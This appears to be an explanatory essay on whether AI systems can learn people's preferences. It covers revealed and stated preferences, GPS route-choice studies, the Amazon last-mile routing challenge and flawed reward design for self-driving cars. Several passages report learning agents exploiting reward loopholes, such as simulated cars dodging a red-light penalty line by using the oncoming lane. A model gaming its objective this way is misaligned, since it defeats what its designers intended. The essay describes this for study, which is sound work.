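# Can an AI system reliably learn what people want in transport, medicine and manufacturing?

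## What would it mean for a machine to learn what people want?

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to infer what people want from what they say and do. It matters wherever someone gives a machine a short instruction and lets it decide the rest, whether the machine drives a car, recommends a treatment or schedules a production line. Inferring what the person wants is difficult because the instruction usually leaves out most of what they care about.

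If a passenger asks a self-driving taxi for the fastest way to the airport and it takes her literally, it might save her four minutes by using back streets, braking late at every junction and cornering as hard as the tyres allow, but she would arrive carsick. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a similar example in Sean Carroll's 2020 interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He points out that "Take me to the airport" does not mean "at all costs". If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, nobody wants a 200-mile detour that ends an hour after the flight has left, and a human driver understands when to give up. Even on an ordinary day, people don't agree on what good driving is. Russell describes some taxi rides that were close to catastrophe the whole way, and others so cautious that he wanted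 to tell the driver to get on with it.

The passenger's words are a *stated goal*, the objective that a person or a designer puts into words. The other things she cares about are *attributes*, which are measurable aspects of the outcome, such as minutes, turns, jolts or the fare. A *weight* is how much one unit of an attribute counts relative to one unit of another. Suppose the back streets take 40 minutes with 24 turns, and the ring road takes 44 minutes with 6. The back streets are faster. But if each turn bothers her as much as an extra half-minute of travel, the back streets count as 52 minutes and the ring road as 47, so following her words literally gives the wrong route.

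A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions, here one complete drive from kerb to terminal. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each step or outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible in total. For this passenger it might be

reward = −(minutes + 0.5 × turns + 2 × jolts),

with a minus sign because all three are nuisances. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that an expert's reward has this form, a weighted sum of known attributes, and gave driving as a task where writing the weights down by hand is hard. A plain weighted sum does have trouble with Russell's broken bridge. Ten minutes' delay costs little until check-in closes, and then it costs the whole trip, so the missed flight needs an entry of its own.

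### What people say, choose and come to endorse

A *stated preference* is what a person says she would choose. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers she wants from what she actually chose. A *considered preference* is what she would endorse after experiencing the outcomes or thinking them through. Often all three agree, so it hardly matters which one the machine learns. Three invented cases show how they can differ.

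A taxi passenger ticks "brisk" on the company's questionnaire, but most mornings she books the smoother, slower service. After trying both for a fortnight, she decides that a brisk ride is worth it only when she is late.

A patient tells her doctor that she wants to live as long as possible, then skips the tablets that make her sick. She may care more about avoiding nausea than about living some extra months, or she may just as easily have forgotten the tablets or been unable to afford the refill. After a month on a lower dose and a proper conversation about what the drug does, she could form a view that neither her answer nor the pill count would have shown.

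In a factory, a line supervisor says she wants the highest output but sets the line at 90% of its rated speed. After seeing a week at full speed, with the jams and scrap it causes, she settles on a speed between the two.

How well behaviour reveals a person's considered view probably depends on the setting. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguished revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which are roughly those that reflect a person's actual interests. They listed five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A first course of chemotherapy involves at least three of these, while a familiar drive to work involves few. Their evidence comes from savings and investment, so applying it to transport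 and medicine is an inference, but it gives some reason to trust commuters' behaviour more than new patients' behaviour as a guide to what they want.

### How a stated goal can miss

Sometimes the goal leaves out something people care about. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine in January 2020 that if you asked anyone on the street what an autonomous car should do, they would say "collision avoidance". But cars that are too focused on avoiding collisions drive slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. Sadigh had also often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The programmers had told the car to avoid contact with moving objects, without distinguishing bags from children or considering the drivers waiting behind.

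A designer can also list the right attributes but give them the wrong weights. Russell's reckless and timid taxi drivers both know that passengers care about time and safety, but they differ in how much risk they accept per minute saved. The same passenger may want a different trade-off when late for a flight than on the way home.

A goal can also be accurate but belong to someone other than the person it affects. Quanta Magazine gives the example of YouTube, which built its recommendation algorithms to maximise viewing time. Around 2018, researchers and users began to notice that the recommendations grew steadily more extreme. One researcher found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. The objective may still have accurately described what the company wanted. Something similar can happen in a factory, where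 the managers who set output targets seldom do the repetitive work that wears out a worker's shoulder.

These faults can all feel the same to a passenger, but they need different repairs. More data about the passenger's choices can correct a wrong weight. Changing the weights cannot add an attribute that the system does not measure. If the system is pursuing the wrong person's goal, better measurement only makes it serve that person more exactly, so somebody has to decide whose preferences count.

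### Where the problem comes from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that economists had officially given up utility, a quantity of satisfaction inside the buyer's head, but that their theory of consumer behavior still contained "vestigial traces" of it. He wanted to build the theory on choices instead. Ten years later he called this idea revealed preference. An observer can infer which basket of goods a buyer prefers by comparing what different baskets cost at different prices, provided the buyer chooses consistently.

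According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a buyer who chooses x when y is also available, for instance because y costs less, reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, adds that the same buyer should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In the airport example, a passenger who takes the ring road while the back streets are open reveals that she prefers the ring road. If turns are the only other thing she minds, her choice also shows that avoiding each turn is worth more than about 13 seconds to her, which is the four-minute difference spread over eighteen turns, but not how much more. None of this follows if she didn't know about the back streets.

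Engineers came to a similar question by reversing their usual problem. A control engineer normally starts with a score, such as tracking error plus fuel used, and looks for the steering rule that does best on it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman started instead with a steering rule and asked for which scores it was the best rule. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied Kalman's question to human operators. They did so because the mathematics required the engineer to define optimal performance, an obligation that in their words "he can only imperfectly fulfill", and designers were trying one score after another until the result looked good.

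Obermayer and Muckler describe a 1960 study in which Leonard compared mathematical models of human operators with the settings that would give the smallest tracking error. The two were close, except for the ailerons in a simulated chase with an F-80 jet, where the operator had controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. The score measured only error and did not account for how the operator was dividing attention between the two axes. Obermayer and Muckler's own calculations were inconclusive. They also warned that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some choice of score, so asking which score a system optimises is useful only if the engineer first restricts which scores may count.

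In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, studied what people want from city travel. Planners then relied on "gravity models", which treated traffic between two districts as proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that these models were of little help to a city that wanted to reroute a bus line or open a railway. He instead modelled the choices of individual travellers, using attributes such as the number of blocks to the bus stop and the minutes of waiting. Because people's tastes differ, these attributes predict only the probability of each choice.

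In AI the decisive paper was Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The paper identified the central problem, which is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how work in economics and machine learning began separately but arrived at similar mathematics. Both fields use choices to infer what is in a person's head, which Samuelson had hoped to do without, but their purposes differ. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a policy that does not exist yet, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a machine from *demonstrations*, recorded examples of a person doing the task.

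### Four tests of reliability

A system has reliably learned what people want if it predicts choices it was not trained on, people endorse the result once they experience it, the result holds in new conditions, and people can notice and correct the system's mistakes. Prediction is the easiest of these to check because researchers can often use records they already have.

A model can forecast a total accurately even when it gives the wrong weights to the factors behind people's choices. In an unusually hard test of prediction, McFadden's team surveyed travellers while the San Francisco area was still building its BART railway, forecast how many would use it, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, after it had opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. The team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. Yet McFadden calls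 the result partly "right for the wrong reasons", because the model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. It also forecast that 14.9 percent of work trips would be by bus and 55.8 percent by people driving alone, but the actual shares were 12.2 and 59.9 percent.

Endorsement requires more than accurate prediction. A video service could predict every click and still fill evenings that its viewers regret. To test for endorsement, researchers have to let people live with the outcome and then ask whether they endorse it. This takes time, and the answers can be misleading because preferences change and people may come to endorse whatever they have got used to. Endorsement is still the only one of the four that would detect when a system has learned a habit the user would like to lose.

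Errors in a model of what people want can stay hidden until conditions change. McFadden's mistake about walking barely affected the overall forecast for BART, but it would have misled a planner choosing between a station car park and a footpath. Rawat and Rust explain more generally that two reward functions can imply the same behaviour in the environment that produced the data but different behaviour once that environment changes. The airport passenger may take the ring road because she dislikes turns or because she likes the view of the river. Her past trips fit both explanations, but the two could predict different choices if the city moves the road into a tunnel. The LessWrong forum post *conditional revealed preference* similarly argues that claims about people's values should predict what they would do with different information or different expectations about how others behave.

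People can correct a system's mistake only if they notice it. A carsick passenger complains at once, but a passenger whose car gives slightly too much weight to turns loses a few minutes a day without ever seeing the route she would have preferred. Similarly, a patient cannot compare her treatment with the one she did not get. The system also has to change its behavior when someone objects, which is the aim of Russell's proposal that machines should stay uncertain about human preferences.

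## How far do people's real routes depart from the fastest one?

Drivers often take a route other than the fastest, though most lose only a few minutes. Researchers know this from GPS devices in ordinary cars, which record routes without relying on drivers' memory. If drivers cared only about time and knew every road, they would take the fastest route almost every day. The difference between their actual routes and the fastest ones therefore gives a first idea of how much an instruction such as "get there fastest" leaves out.

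### Private cars and taxis

Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars for 18 months in four European cities. They grouped the 92,419 recorded drives by origin and destination to compare each person's drives between, for example, home and work. On about a third of these routine trips, the driver always took the same route. People who had made the same journey more than 20 times tended to have a clear favourite route.

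The researchers then asked a popular online routing service for suggestions. It offered up to three routes per trip, taking typical traffic into account. On about 53% of routine trips, the driver's favourite route was not the service's first choice. On about 34%, none of the driver's routes matched any of the service's suggestions. But the detours were limited, with most recorded positions inside a narrow ellipse around the straight line from start to finish. The ellipse grew in proportion to the trip's length.

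These percentages describe how far apart the routes lay on the map, and a driver can take none of the suggested routes and still lose almost no time. Lima and colleagues also stress that the suggested routes were optimal only according to the service's own traffic model, so some drivers may have known a faster route.

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, measured how much longer drivers' trips took than the fastest route. They tracked 143 drivers in Minneapolis–St. Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008, recording 25,157 trips. They calculated the fastest route from the speeds participants' cars had recorded on each road at that time of day. Only 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. Among commutes, which are longer and offer more alternatives, the share was 13.5%. But about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost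 90% took less than five minutes longer. Counting only exact matches therefore makes these drivers look much less interested in saving time than they were, although five minutes is about a fifth of the average commute there.

The sample was not typical, because the researchers recruited commuters likely to be affected by the reopening of a collapsed motorway bridge, and some of them were probably still working out their best route. But *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* reports similar figures. About 28% of observed routes matched the fastest path exactly, and about 38% matched it when up to a tenth of the route could differ.

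Zhu and Levinson also tested the programs that planners use to list the routes a driver might consider. They took 657 drives from home to work and counted a match when 90% of the route overlapped. The fastest route matched only 9% of the routes people used. Even the best program, which varied the travel times at random and recalculated the fastest route 192 times, matched only 44%. A machine-learning system that compares the chosen route with a list of alternatives will draw poor conclusions if the list leaves out the roads people consider.

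Taxis provide far more data. Waldburger's master's thesis, *Large-scale analysis of taxi drivers' route choice behaviour* (2020), reconstructed over 2 million trips in San Francisco, Shanghai and Vienna. The drivers' routes were about 10% longer than the shortest route and 10–20% slower than the fastest. The 10–20% figure deserves less weight than the Minneapolis measurements because the thesis appears to have calculated the fastest routes from speed limits instead of observed traffic. Taxi routes may also reflect the driver's preferences rather than the passenger's. On long trips, drivers in Shanghai and Vienna strongly preferred shorter routes to faster ones, which might suit a driver who pays for fuel better than a passenger in a hurry.

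### What a few extra minutes may contain

Suppose a commuter regularly takes a route four minutes slower than the fastest one. She may be avoiding a toll, a difficult turn across traffic or a junction that makes her tense. She may enjoy the view. Or she may prefer a road that takes 30 minutes every day to one that takes 20 on a good day and 50 on a bad one. Zhu and Levinson cite earlier research showing that drivers care about tolls, stops, traffic lights, reliability and scenery.

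Other explanations have nothing to do with the roads she likes. She may be dropping a child at school. The Minneapolis study treated a drive as one trip unless the driver switched off the engine or stopped for about five minutes, so a quick drop-off would look like a detour. She may never have tried the faster road, or she may misjudge how long it takes, as people systematically do. The road may not be faster at all if the estimate misses a queue she knows about. Repetition doesn't show that she prefers her route either, since a driver who has taken the same one a hundred times may have found the one that suits her or may have stopped looking for alternatives.

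Zhu and Levinson review a study that tracked 1,500 taxis in Nagoya, Japan, for two months. Many drivers used a toll road even when it was slower than the free alternatives. The researchers attributed this to poor knowledge of the road network or of how reliable the travel times were. GPS tracks alone cannot confirm that explanation, because drivers who knew the roads well but disliked some feature of the free ones could have taken the same routes.

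### Pricing comfort and predictability in minutes

Transport economists put numbers on such trade-offs when they judge whether a new road or railway is worth its cost. They start with the *value of travel time*, which is roughly what a traveller would pay to save an hour. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $21.80 per person-hour (*Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2026). California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists this federal figure for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities.

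At today's rate of $21.80 an hour, five minutes are worth $1.82 and 30 seconds about 18 cents. So on half of the trips in Minneapolis, drivers gave up less than 18 cents' worth of time. A mild dislike of traffic lights, or not noticing the difference, would be enough to explain that.

Economists usually account for discomfort by multiplying the minutes people spend in it. US federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), which the department has since updated, also doubles waiting time, based on a meta-analysis of more than 130 European estimates. It does the same for time spent walking or cycling to a stop or between services.

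Suppose a traveller is choosing between two buses. The express takes 32 minutes, with a 12-minute wait and a 20-minute ride. The local bus takes 35 minutes, with a 3-minute wait and a 32-minute ride. If waiting counts double, the express comes to 2 × 12 + 20 = 44 weighted minutes and the local bus to 2 × 3 + 32 = 38. The local bus takes three minutes longer but is better for her by six weighted minutes, or $2.18 at the US rate. A journey planner that ranked the buses by arrival time would recommend the express, although she would prefer the local bus.

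Crowding works the same way. With a hypothetical multiplier of 1.5 for standing in a packed carriage rather than sitting in an empty one, a 20-minute journey would count as 30 minutes. The Department for Transport accepts that people will pay more to shorten crowded or congested journeys, and it refers rail planners to a separate handbook for the values. For other kinds of transport, it wants more research before it recommends any values.

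Economists often measure predictability by the standard deviation of travel time, which reflects how widely the time varies from day to day. Suppose a commuter treats each minute of standard deviation as half a minute of extra travel. A road that averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 then counts as 31 minutes, and one that averages 26 with a standard deviation of 12 counts as 32, so she takes the first road even though it is slower on average. USDOT asks applicants for road and freight funding to show that any value they put on reliability is distinct from ordinary time savings, because otherwise they could count the same benefit twice.

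These official values would give a navigation system a sensible starting point, but they are a poor guide to any one person's preferences. The British figures for most travellers come from stated preferences, because the Department for Transport found it hard to collect enough good data on what people actually choose. The averages are also uncertain, so the department tells analysts to test their results with values 25% higher and lower for commuting, and 60% higher and lower for other personal travel. It uses a national average for personal travel because values based on each traveller's willingness to pay would steer investment towards people with higher incomes. An average may be fair for planning a railway, but it doesn't show how much a particular passenger dislikes turning. A system has to learn that from individual choices, as researchers have tried to do with Pittsburgh taxi drivers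 and Google Maps users.

### What Amazon's delivery drivers did

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to see whether a program could learn to order a day's deliveries as an experienced driver would. Amazon gives its drivers a computed sequence of stops. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, drivers often depart from such plans because they know which roads are hard to use in heavy traffic, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together.

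*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants could study 6,112 of these routes, which averaged 148 stops each, and then had to predict the order of stops on the other 3,072. Amazon had rated all 3,072 as high quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity.

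In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, the winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), calculated the quickest possible tour for 1,107 of the high-quality routes in the training data. The drivers' tours took 12.9% longer on average, or about 23 more minutes of driving per route. Maps of the routes showed that drivers usually finished all the stops in one small zone before moving to the next, while the quickest tour wove in and out of zones. Drivers also tended to visit the zones in a regular order.

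The winners turned these patterns into constraints and let an optimiser search for a quick tour that broke as few of them as possible. For part of the zone order, their program copied the past route that had the most zones in common with the new one. The competition scored each predicted tour by its difference from the driver's, with zero for a perfect match. On the 1,107 routes, Cook and colleagues obtained these average scores:

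| Tour | Score (lower is closer to the driver's) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest tour | 0.070 |
| Quickest tour that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The winners' program, as improved after the competition | 0.020 |
| Tour that follows the driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

By this score, a driver's tour therefore differs from the fastest one mostly in the order of the zones. Delivery windows, which customers had stated, helped much less to predict the drivers' tours. The winners estimated that the drivers missed 647 windows in 163,177 stops, while tours that ignored the windows missed just under 700. Few stops had a window that mattered, and adding the windows to the full set of constraints made the predictions worse.

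On the hidden test routes, the winning entry scored 0.0248, and the next two scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The ninth-placed team scored 0.0504, according to the University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through*, and the zone rule alone scored about the same on the training routes. Machine learning had no obvious advantage. The winners did not train a neural network, and *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), by another team, found that about 6,000 routes were too few for learned models to beat simpler ones. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) later used a method that worked backwards from the drivers' routes to the costs that would explain them, and its score would have ranked second among the finalists.

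The data don't support reading the 23 minutes as the value drivers place on parking and convenience. The zones came from Amazon's planning system, and Amazon never released the tours it had given to the drivers. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their program recovered the drivers' behaviour and how far Amazon's planning. The team that struggled with machine learning wrote that most drivers follow Amazon's navigation, which suggests they don't often depart from the plan. The competition also scored new tours only on their resemblance to past ones, and did not test whether drivers would be happier with them.

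### Do drivers follow navigation advice?

The same difficulty arises with anyone who drives with a navigation app. If a driver follows the app's recommendation, her route reflects both her objective and the app's, and a system that learns from it may be learning partly from the app.

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models part of this problem. Each simulated traveller either accepts the recommended route or takes a default, which is the route that would be fastest on empty roads. When the two routes are the same, the planner cannot tell whether the traveller meant to follow the advice. It can learn about compliance only when it recommends a route other than the default. Similarly, drivers in the European study whose favourite route matched the service's first suggestion may never have consulted a navigation service.

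In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), a simulated traffic operator learns how likely drivers are to comply and adjusts its advice. Average travel time came within 2% of what perfect compliance would give, but it was only 0.2% shorter than when the operator assumed everyone would obey, at least on the simulated network.

Neither paper measures how often real drivers follow advice. A field study would need to record which route the app recommended, which route the driver took and, ideally, which route she would have taken without the app. The GPS studies in Europe and Minneapolis recorded only the routes drivers took. Amazon had both the plans and the routes drivers took, but published only the latter.

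## Why can't engineers simply write the trade-offs down?

The airport passenger's reward function weighed minutes, turns and jolts, and an engineer could add traffic lights, parking and predictable arrival times. Many engineers train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the reward is typically a weighted sum.

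Engineers can easily write the trade-offs down as a formula, but it is hard to get the formula right. The main evidence comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the reward formulas that other researchers had published for self-driving cars. Most of the formulas they could score gave more points to a drive that ended in a crash than to a car that stayed parked.

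### Many attributes and many people

Knox and colleagues list the attributes a driving reward might need: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. They tried to define three of these precisely and had difficulty with each.

Even progress toward the destination is hard to score. Suppose engineers score a car by the share of the route it covers. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, because both average 50% progress. Any commuter would prefer the service that cancels. How bad it is to stop short also depends on the errand. A passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which.

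A driver who breaks the law can lose money or spend time in court or prison, and these have no obvious common unit. Comfort is even harder to quantify. A passenger may be frightened just before a late but safe stop, when she cannot tell whether the driver has seen the queue ahead. A reward that counts only jolts would miss that fear. Asking her to rate every ride would be a nuisance, and her answers could be biased, so the researchers wonder whether checking if she books again would be better.

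Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about how much each goal should count. The passenger gains from a faster trip, while a pedestrian only bears the risk. The owner pays for fuel and repairs, and a regulator has to consider everyone on the road. Official measures can conflict too. California requires companies to report every collision and how far their cars travel between disengagements, which are moments when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early makes the car look worse on disengagements and better on collisions.

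Researchers' own tests are no more consistent. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that the CARLA simulator penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan's scoring, used in another driving benchmark, ignores red lights but penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise a car's score.

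Engineers could combine the attributes by converting them all to money, as transport economists do with travel time. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. But someone would still have to decide whose willingness to pay counts. A weighted sum can also miss balanced options, however carefully the engineer chooses the weights.

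### A crash or a parked car?

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. They then applied eight "sanity checks". Four were for definite faults, namely unsafe hints about how to drive, a ranking of drives that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes. The other four were for warning signs, such as missing attributes, attributes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

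To test the ranking, the researchers compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. This can happen without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of a 10 km trip and loses 20 for a crash. A crash halfway leaves it with 50 − 20 = 30 points, while the parked car has none.

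The two rewards that passed this test failed a stricter one, which measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip +100 and a trip that ends in a crash −100. If the trip succeeds with probability p, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when

100p − 100(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.5. At this *indifference point* the car has nothing to gain or lose by setting off. With any better odds, driving earns more than staying parked.

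The researchers convert this probability into a distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip the car drives before crashing. With p = 0.5 and 10 km trips, the car completes one trip per crash, so it covers 10 + 5 = 15 km per crash. A penalty that looks as large as the prize would therefore make it worthwhile to send out a car that crashes every 15 km.

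The same formula can be used to estimate a realistic penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so one crash per million km is a reasonable target. On 10 km trips, that means about 100,000 successes for every crash. If a success is still worth 100, the crash penalty has to be about 100,000 × 100, or 10 million. If the trip is worth $20 to the passenger, that penalty is equivalent to about $2 million. Few people tuning a formula by hand would start with numbers so far apart.

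None of the nine rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, the increase in risk they took from a study of blood alcohol. Even the strictest reward would have favoured deploying a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, so it is unfair to judge it by real-world standards, but that objection doesn't apply to the other eight.

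### Why designers choose mild penalties

Designers have a practical reason to set mild penalties, because a car crashes constantly at the start of training. If each crash subtracts 10 million points, staying still scores better than driving at the car's current skill, so the car learns not to move and never improves. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this problem with rewards that contain only penalties, where the best strategy is often not to move and one training method settled on speeds near zero.

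Knox and colleagues reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives, but how bad a crash is for people does not. They suggest starting from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that can already drive reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer could set the true penalty first, train with a much smaller one and raise it to the true value as the car improves. This answers the objection in principle, but they left testing whether cars can learn well this way to later work.

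The indifference point is also only the crash rate that the reward allows, and a trained car may crash much less often. Even a penalty of 100 makes it worth slowing down for two seconds to prevent a collision. A mild penalty does the most harm when being careful means giving up a lot of reward, as in thick fog, when the safe choice is not to drive at all.

### Hints that become goals

Because most of the value of a trip comes at its end, a learning car may drive for a long time with little feedback on how well it is doing. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles, keeping away from them and steering straight.

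These are usually good driving habits, but they are not what passengers want from a trip, and sometimes they get in the way. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing paper, the cars failed to find the fastest line through the bends partly because their reward kept them in the middle of the track. These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The problem can grow as systems improve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which a system's behaviour changed abruptly and it did much worse on the true objective.

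There is a safe way to give hints. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

without changing which behaviour is best. Here Φ is any score for how promising a situation is, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the number of kilometres left. Driving a kilometre closer earns 1 point and driving a kilometre away loses 1, so going round in circles earns nothing. The designer also has to give every ending the same Φ. Otherwise, on a 10 km trip, a crash halfway would collect 5 points and a parked car none, and the reward would again favour the crash. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers with shaping, and none of them gave this or any other guarantee.

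A designer can also leave out an attribute such as comfort, as the airport passenger did in her instruction, and the car is then not penalized for jolting her. More recent designs often include comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for braking and for abrupt changes in steering or throttle. But adding attributes risks counting the same harm twice, for instance when one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair bills.

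### Adjusting the numbers until the car behaves

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and changed the numbers until they were satisfied. This removes faults that show up in the test runs, but it can fit the reward to one training method and one set of roads.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well experts write trade-offs down as rewards. In their survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts a task in which an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when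 it was not thirsty. The experts had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

Even so, 53% of them wrote a reward whose best strategy was not the one they intended, and 68% fitted the reward too closely to their own learning algorithm or its settings. Many had scored each situation separately, but the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole run. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking. Some researchers therefore treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than as an instruction.

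### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 findings describe papers from roughly 2017 to 2020, and driving software has improved a lot since. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driver called Gigaflow entirely in simulation, on 1.6 billion km of traffic in which it controlled every vehicle. They gave each simulated driver different random weights, so some were cautious and others ran red lights. The user can set the weights after training. When every driver's weights put safety first, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers travel less far than that between police-reported crashes, but the two figures are not directly comparable because every simulated car used the same software.

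Random weights produce a range of drivers, but someone still has to choose which one to put on the road, and every driver in the range has the same attributes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) saw the effect of this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, when they used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator marked a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive around the line by using the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected were of this kind.

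They could fix that fault with another penalty, but giving way was harder to build into the reward. A car at a give-way line should stop only if another vehicle has priority, and the researchers had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded, so they left giving way out of the reward. In 63 staged encounters no cars crashed, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, behaviour changed in only one encounter. Human drivers learn this rule early, and the researchers suggest using recordings of human driving to teach it to the software.

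In other recent papers, researchers still set the numbers by hand. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car gains 2 points for stopping when its passenger orders an emergency stop and loses 50 for keeping its speed or accelerating. The researchers chose these values "after empirical fine-tuning". *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists more than a dozen values, including 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. Nobody can judge such a list by reading it, because a small penalty that applies every second may add up to more than a large one that applies once.

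*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle. If we apply the indifference test to those two numbers alone, the indifference point on 10 km trips is one crash every 9 km, which is looser than in the example above. The reward alone therefore cannot be what keeps the car safe. The car wouldn't necessarily drive badly, because "safe" reinforcement learning normally places a separate limit on risk alongside the reward.

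*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned the ranking test into a score that designers can use while they work. The score, called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, compares a reward's ranking of pairs of trajectories with a person's. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties and the two agree on 12 of 15 pairs, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

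Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Six of them saw the alignment score as they worked, and agents trained on their rewards landed successfully 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The size of the benefit is uncertain with so few people. Those who saw the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

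### Letting a language model write the reward

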